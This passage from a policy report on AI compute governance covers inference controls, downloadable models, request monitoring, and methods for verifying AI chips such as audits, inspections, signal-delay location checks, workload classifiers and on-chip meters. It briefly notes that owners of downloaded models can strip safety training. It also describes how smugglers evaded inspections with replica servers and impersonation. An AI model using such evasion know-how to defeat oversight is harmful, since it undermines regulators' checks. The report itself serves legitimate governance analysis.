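Some cloud companies serve other developers' models, which can add a second layer of control. Google keeps requests and answers for 60 days for certain advanced models on its cloud, including some Claude models, regardless of how the model's developer handles its own records. Ansari finds that ten of the 20 controls could be central tools for such a platform, compared with seven for a national regulator, five for countries acting together and one for companies making voluntary commitments.

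A customer who rents bare chips and installs a model has more privacy, because the provider doesn't ordinarily see the questions or answers, though it can still meter and disconnect the machines. Nvidia's H100 can run work in a protected mode that hides it from the provider and produces evidence of which software is running. None of the four companies in Ansari's study offered that evidence through its ordinary service for sending requests to a model. Technical tests would have to establish whether outsiders can reliably tell inference from training.

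Limits on rented chips affect inference much less than training. Under the November 2026 export rule, a Chinese company can use about 750 H100s at one data centre without a licence. That is far too few for a 10^26 FLOP training run, but at 10% utilization the chips could run 93 copies of the 100-billion-parameter model and write about 32 million ordinary answers a day. A much lower limit would reduce the number of users the company could serve, but only a limit below eight chips would prevent it from running one full copy on an eight-chip server.

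Countries without large AI clusters may still have some influence over inference, because they can set conditions for services sold to their citizens. Ansari notes that for much of the world, inference is the only stage of AI that a government can effectively regulate. Enforcement gets complicated when the user, the data centre, and the headquarters of the cloud company and the chip designer are in four different countries.

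### Downloadable models on private hardware

Someone who has downloaded a model and owns a suitable machine can run the model without sending requests to a company. No company can cut off their access by suspending an account, and they can remove filters or retrain the model to ignore its safety training. The developer can't recall downloaded copies.

The machine needed for inference can be quite small. Rounding each parameter to four bits causes some loss of quality but shrinks the 100-billion-parameter model to 50 gigabytes, so it fits on one H100. The chip could then read the model up to 67 times a second, which is fast enough for a single user. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 4 gigabytes and could run on many laptops. If one machine is too small, volunteer networks such as Petals can split a model among several owners' computers.

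A shortage of chips can still slow private use and limit its scale. Someone with one server can run a fraud scheme that sends thousands of messages a day, but can't run a model that reasons at length for hundreds of millions of people. The same limit applies to someone who steals a closed model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that stolen and downloadable models become less valuable if they need a lot of inference to perform at their best, because whoever obtains them has to pay for it.

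Goemans and colleagues worry about the opposite effect. If extra inference helps downloadable models catch up with closed ones, criminals won't need to get around a closed model's safeguards. Both arguments can be right, because the cost of extra inference matters a lot to someone who wants to run a large service but hardly at all to someone who needs one answer and is willing to wait a few days for it. Chip limits offer little protection against the second kind of user unless the model is too large for any hardware they can get.

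### Objections to monitoring use

Requests to a chatbot can contain medical histories, legal problems and trade secrets, whereas a record of chip-hours reveals little about anyone's private life. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and says it is unsettled whether privacy laws would allow monitoring detailed enough for enforcement. People might also stop asking sensitive but harmless questions if they thought a government could read them.

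Providers may not need to read everything to control inference. They already count tokens for billing and can use those counts to detect unusually heavy use without seeing its content. An automated filter could look for a few serious dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, and keep a record only when it found one. Protected hardware might eventually let a filter inspect a customer's work without showing it to the provider.

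Even a good filter would produce many false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and its filter wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. Reviewers would have to check about 100,000 harmless requests every day. Goemans and colleagues suggest opening the records only if a warning coincides with a jump in the customer's inference that has no known legitimate reason. If 1% of the false alarms coincided with such a jump, about 1,000 a day would remain. But this rule would miss a dangerous request that needs only an ordinary amount of compute.

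Monitoring every token with a model a tenth as large as the main one adds about 10% to the compute needed. For a fleet of a million H100s, that is equivalent to 100,000 chips, or about $2 billion a year at the March 2026 contract price. A filter with a billion parameters would add only 1%, though it might make more mistakes. The large developers already pay for filters of some kind, so a legal duty to monitor would cost them less than it would cost a small cloud company that has none.

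Regulators could learn about some harms without monitoring requests. Ansari suggests borrowing from medicine, where doctors and companies report the side effects of drugs already on sale. In a similar system for AI, people could report harm they had seen a model cause, even if the model had been downloaded. This would protect privacy better than a filter and cost much less, but the reports would arrive after the harm, which is too late for the worst risks.

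Strict monitoring could also drive customers to downloadable models. Businesses would have reason to switch to protect confidential work, and criminals to avoid detection. Providers can limit this by monitoring only the most capable models and for only the most serious dangers, so that most customers notice nothing. Customers who switch give up the best closed models, but they lose less when extra inference narrows the gap between those models and downloadable ones.

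## Tests of ways to verify chips and their use

Most compute rules rely on companies' self-reported figures. Ansari pointed out in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check a developer's compute figure. A regulator may want to know how many chips somebody has, where they are, how much work they did and what kind. No single method can check all of this, and some are much closer to use than others.

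| Method | Who has to cooperate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of cloud records | The cloud provider | Billing records exist; compute audits for regulators are a proposal |
| Physical inspection | The site's owner and usually its government | In use |
| Location by signal delay | Whoever operates the chip | Commercial software and small trials |
| Classification of workloads | The cloud provider, or a utility for power data | Tested on data from a cooperative computing centre |
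| Metering and limits inside chips | The chip designer | Proposal, with no working prototype |

### Auditing a provider's records

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how to calculate compute use from a cloud provider's billing records. The provider calculates the FLOP of each job, adds up each customer's jobs and checks the result against the chip-hours it billed. It then reports the totals twice a year to BIS or a BIS-approved auditor.

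Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds, and achieves 40% utilization:

**10,000 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP**

That is just above the EU threshold of 10^25. An auditor can check the number of chips and the time against the bills, but speed and utilization are harder to establish.

| Peak speed used | Utilization | Result (FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? |
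|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 16-bit | 38% | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 16-bit | 40% | 1.03 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 16-bit | 50% | 1.28 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 8-bit | 40% | 2.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 40% | 4.10 × 10^25 | Yes |

In this example, a difference of two percentage points in utilization determines whether the developer has extra legal duties. A provider that can't measure utilization can assume a standard value or infer one from power use, but either could easily be off by more than two points. The European Commission's 30% tolerance would cover the error from assuming 30% utilization when the true figure is 40%, which lowers the result by a quarter, but not a mistake about the number format, which doubles the result. A bill doesn't show which format each part of the run used, so the auditor has to ask the developer.

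These audits also depend on the provider keeping honest records. If a customer splits a run among several clouds, no single provider sees the total, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Reporting twice a year is too slow to stop a run in progress, since a 30-day run could end five months before the regulator hears of it.

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten verification methods, all of which they think governments and companies could introduce within about a year. They call compute audits "novel" and give them a medium rating for effectiveness. The ratings are their own judgement, not the results of tests.

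### Inspecting the hardware

Physical inspection is the most established method. An inspector picks chips at random from the owner's inventory, finds them in the racks and compares their serial numbers with export records. The sample doesn't have to be very large. If a share *d* of the declared chips is missing and the inspector looks for *n* of them, then:

**chance of finding a gap ≈ 1 − (1 − d)^n**

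If 5% of the chips are missing, a sample of 60 gives a 95% chance of noticing. If only 1% are missing, the same chance requires a sample of 300. These sample sizes are about the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000.

The formula works only if the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers set up non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace machines they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check in advance who will meet them, look for tampered labels and make sure the machines run. They still rate on-site inspection as highly effective, which seems too favorable given the Supermicro case.

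Inspectors also need an accurate list of the chips that should be there. BIS knows how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer, but this doesn't show how many the customer still has, and the ordinary record-keeping rules don't require an inventory.

Nvidia also does its own checks. In autumn 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had counted every GPU deployed by Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But counting the chips at Megaspeed's sites doesn't show where the allegedly missing ones went, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in the result.

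Visits take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest two checks that take less. The first is live video. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras, as nuclear inspectors do, or direct an employee who walks through the building with a camera. The video could be artificially generated, so the auditor should make unpredictable requests, such as opening a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective.

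The second is to ask owners to ship chips, chosen at random by serial number, to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chips and return them. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time.

Avellar and Grunewald expect these returns to cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs found that the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 1% were missing, BIS would have to ask the site for 300, which is much more disruptive. If BIS spread the 300 requests over a country with 100,000 chips, they would be fewer than the 450 chips that data centres there replace each year anyway, but BIS would learn little about any particular owner.

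None of these checks finds undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, once concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. It now uses a wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors would also need other leads, such as satellite images and electricity records.

### Measuring where a chip is

A chip's location can be estimated from how quickly it answers a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 kilometres a second, and have to go both ways:

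**greatest distance ≈ ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s**

A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, and a reply after one millisecond means that it is within about 100 kilometres. If several servers time the chip's replies, the chip must be in the area where the circles around them overlap. These distances assume signals in fibre, but radio signals travel faster, at nearly the speed of light, so a more cautious limit would be 150 kilometres per millisecond of reply time.

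An operator can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one may only mean that the network is slow. This is why the method needs trusted servers close to where chips are supposed to be.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried this on rented GPUs, using public measuring devices around the world and no special access from the cloud provider.

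| Test | Result | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| B200, 168 devices | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| V100, 167 devices | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |

The B200 result was better because one device was close enough to get a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was at most 79 kilometres from it. For the V100, an older Nvidia chip, the nearest reliable device gave a limit of 298 kilometres. In a cruder test with 30 reference points, the tightest limit was 3,168 kilometres. That test couldn't rule out that a machine supposed to be in Sofia was actually in Reykjavik.

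A method with an error of 270 kilometres can distinguish Kuala Lumpur from China, but it might not distinguish Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. The trial also covered very few machines, and nobody tried to disguise where they were. Alpay and Alpay compared their results with the sites the providers claimed, so they didn't independently confirm the machines' locations.

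The server also has to verify that the right chip is answering. Otherwise, an owner could move the chip and leave a different one to reply. Recent Nvidia chips can identify themselves with a secret cryptographic key stored in the hardware, but someone with the chip and a well-equipped laboratory might be able to extract the key.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying GPUs by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which they update it varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. Each challenge includes a new number that changes the race, so the owner can't replay an old answer.

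They ran each of two such numbers ten times on each of 24 H200s, for 480 runs in all. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%). This is a harder test of identity than Alpay and Alpay's own fingerprint trial, which distinguished two chips of different models.

But 98.8% accuracy isn't enough for a large fleet. If the same error rate held for 100,000 chips, checking each chip once would misidentify about 1,200. Tee and Happel also haven't shown that a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, heats up or travels.

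Timing is also a difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and if that varied by just 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the chip's location would be uncertain by about 2,900 kilometres. The fingerprint is therefore promising for identifying a chip, but it can't yet be used to locate one.

Signal-delay checks look cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, drawing on the same earlier study, estimates less than $1 million over several years. Even the higher figure is small compared with the price of the chips, since 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each cost $250 million. The method can't track a chip during shipping or storage, though, because the chip has to be switched on and connected.

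### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers location checks in a product called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers, and the program sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report, the software locates chips by timing messages to Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services.

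Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025, mainly as a tool for managing data centres. Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was of little use against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly made it a condition for Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking to become official partners, which get preferred access to chips.

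On 30 November, Nvidia went further and said it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all were GB200s, 100,000 GPUs would equal only about 253,000 H100e, just over 1% of what companies had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia also gave no starting date and didn't explain how it would check locations during audits.

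The strength of the evidence also depends on a chip's generation. NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence works with its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but offers cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The product gives weaker evidence for H100s and H200s, which are Hopper chips.

The Chip Security Act would make checks like these a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026 that would have required the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on exported AI chips, using techniques feasible when the bill became law. It would also have required chipmakers to report credible information about diverted chips and the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

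The version that negotiators cleared for the annual defence bill appears more flexible. On 4 December, before Congress had released the final text, Eastland reported that it would require advanced chips sent abroad to have "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that could prevent diversion to countries such as China. If the final law keeps the word "or", a company might comply by keeping good records of its chips, without measuring signal delays. The Commerce Department would then decide how strict the requirement is in practice.

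An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's own requirement makes it hard to maintain that tracking may be infeasible. It is still fair to call it untested, because nobody has published a large trial in which operators tried to cheat. The Korea Times reported that, by 11 November, the administration had given lawmakers comments on the three chip bills but hadn't endorsed them.

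### Telling what a chip is doing

A chip in the right country can still train a model that its owner hasn't declared. The chips in a large training run exchange data in regular bursts. Software can learn to recognise such patterns in records of power use, network traffic, memory traffic and processor activity, without reading the customer's code.

Ansari reports that classifiers of this kind identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They were trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a public collection of records from a university computing centre whose users had no reason to disguise their work. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users who try to disguise training as something else. The classifiers are also less accurate when a training run is spread over several providers.

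A classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six warnings are wrong. Filtering out small jobs first would help a lot, because the regulator cares only about the largest runs.

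Training may also become harder for classifiers to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its training time producing answers, which looks like inference to anyone watching the hardware. The 95% figure doesn't establish how well a classifier would handle this.

Electricity data are easier to get, since a utility can provide them without the operator's help. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 12.8 megawatts and use 9.2 gigawatt-hours in 30 days, not counting cooling. A meter reading could disprove a claim that the chips had been idle, but not a claim that they had been simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms, and regulators would need one before relying on this method.

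Small training runs are hard to detect from a site's total power use. Training the language model BLOOM, released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That would be 0.15% of the load at a 100-megawatt site.

### Functions built into chips

Some of the hardware for stronger checks already exists. An H100 has counters that track its operations, memory traffic and power use. Its protected mode, called "confidential computing", also lets others verify the chip's identity using its built-in key. Nvidia didn't design this mode to withstand an owner who wants to deceive a regulator and can tamper with the chip in a laboratory.

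Ansari describes three proposed ways to build a meter that a regulator could trust:

- adapting the existing counters, which would be cheapest but easiest to tamper with
- spreading thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which stops part of it when an authorised allowance runs out
- adding a separate "guarantee processor" in a protected enclosure, which watches everything that enters or leaves the AI chip

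The security circuits wouldn't take much space. Ten thousand of them with 40,000 transistors each would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per circuit would be enough once designers added protection against physical attacks. The guarantee processor would be easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down because all data would pass through it.

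No working prototype of such a meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies started at the beginning of 2027, the meter would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Another proposal is to verify individual training runs. The developer regularly saves copies of the model and records the data used between them. An inspector then picks a few of these intervals, repeats that part of the training on a computer both sides trust, and checks that the results match the saved copies. Repeating 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $1.6 million at the March 2026 contract price, which isn't prohibitive. But researchers haven't yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure, and the method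 can check only declared runs.

The most ambitious proposals would let a regulator stop a chip. One would slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed if its licence expired. Another would require signatures from several governments before a large training run could begin. Ansari rates the licence as needing further research and the shared approval as speculative.

How secure these functions have to be depends on who might attack them. A company that wants to avoid paperwork probably won't take chips apart under a microscope, and existing protections can make cheating more expensive than complying. A government could defeat the protection on individual chips, though doing this to thousands would be very hard. Ansari therefore argues for hardware that at least shows signs of tampering for inspectors to find later, rather than hardware that is impossible to break.

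### A worldwide register and a cap on training

The "Compute Pause Button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues combines many of these methods. A worldwide register would track advanced chips and key components from the factory to the data centre. Operators would need authorisation to run clusters above a certain size. Chips would stop once they reached a cap on FLOP and need regular licences to keep working. Export controls and production quotas would limit how many chips reached the market and who could buy them.

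Al Ramiah and colleagues don't set final thresholds. They mention two figures from other regulatory proposals as examples, 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. An expert panel would revise the limits as algorithms improved. With these example figures, a cluster just below the first limit could reach the second very quickly at 40% utilization:

**10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days**

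An audit afterwards could not stop such a run. The scheme needs either approval in advance or an automatic control inside the chips.

A cap on each chip wouldn't be enough by itself. A run of 10^25 FLOP shared among 10,000 chips is only 10^21 FLOP per chip, which an H100 does in about a month of ordinary work. The chip's count could be the same whether it took part in one huge run or did thousands of small jobs for different customers. The scheme would therefore also restrict which chips can connect to one another at high speed. That would help against a normal cluster, but less against training methods that need little communication between sites.

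To verify all this, inspectors would need a nearly complete register, meters that owners can't alter, and access to data centres in every country with many chips, including rivals of the United States. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware parts aren't ready. Ansari finds the same problem in treaty proposals generally: cloud records and inspections can be used for monitoring now, but the functions that would matter most between governments that distrust each other are still being researched.

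A more modest agreement could begin with registration and inspections. It would leave more room for cheating, but it wouldn't have to wait until the 2030s for new chips.

### Objections to building in more control

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). This is a serious objection to off-switches, since a flaw in one could let an attacker shut down thousands of data centres at once.

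The objection to remote shutdown applies less to location checks, since a chip can answer a message without giving anyone the power to turn it off. Nvidia's software can monitor chips but can't disable them, and customers can inspect its code. Still, any program that sends data out of a data centre gives attackers another target. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors, has had repeated security flaws even though Intel designed it for security.

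Tracking can also expose business secrets. Fleet Intelligence collects data on how busy chips are, from which a competitor could learn a good deal about a cloud company's customers. A regulator doesn't need most of this data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a chip time the signals itself and report only that it is in an allowed area. This would answer the privacy objection well, but it depends on hardware that companies haven't built yet.

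Foreign buyers may not trust chips that the American government can track or, eventually, switch off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Other countries could also worry about depending on such chips. For now, worried buyers have few alternatives because Huawei produces so little, and tracking might persuade the United States to approve sales that it would otherwise refuse. This is a better defence of tracking than of remote off-switches. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip could reassure buyers, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

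Chips already in use are a harder problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that new chips with built-in controls would need more than a year to make up most of the world's compute. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two, but they will still work.

Software updates could add location checks to many existing chips, a large advantage over new hardware. But owners would have to install the updates, and the owner of a smuggled chip won't. A register could show which chips had stopped responding. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, hardware faults would stop only about nine chips a week from responding in a fleet of 100,000. Maintenance and network failures would temporarily stop many more, so inspectors would have to wait before treating a missing response as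 suspicious. They could then ask the owner to produce the chip, but if it had left the country, they would have to trace it through shipping records and informants.
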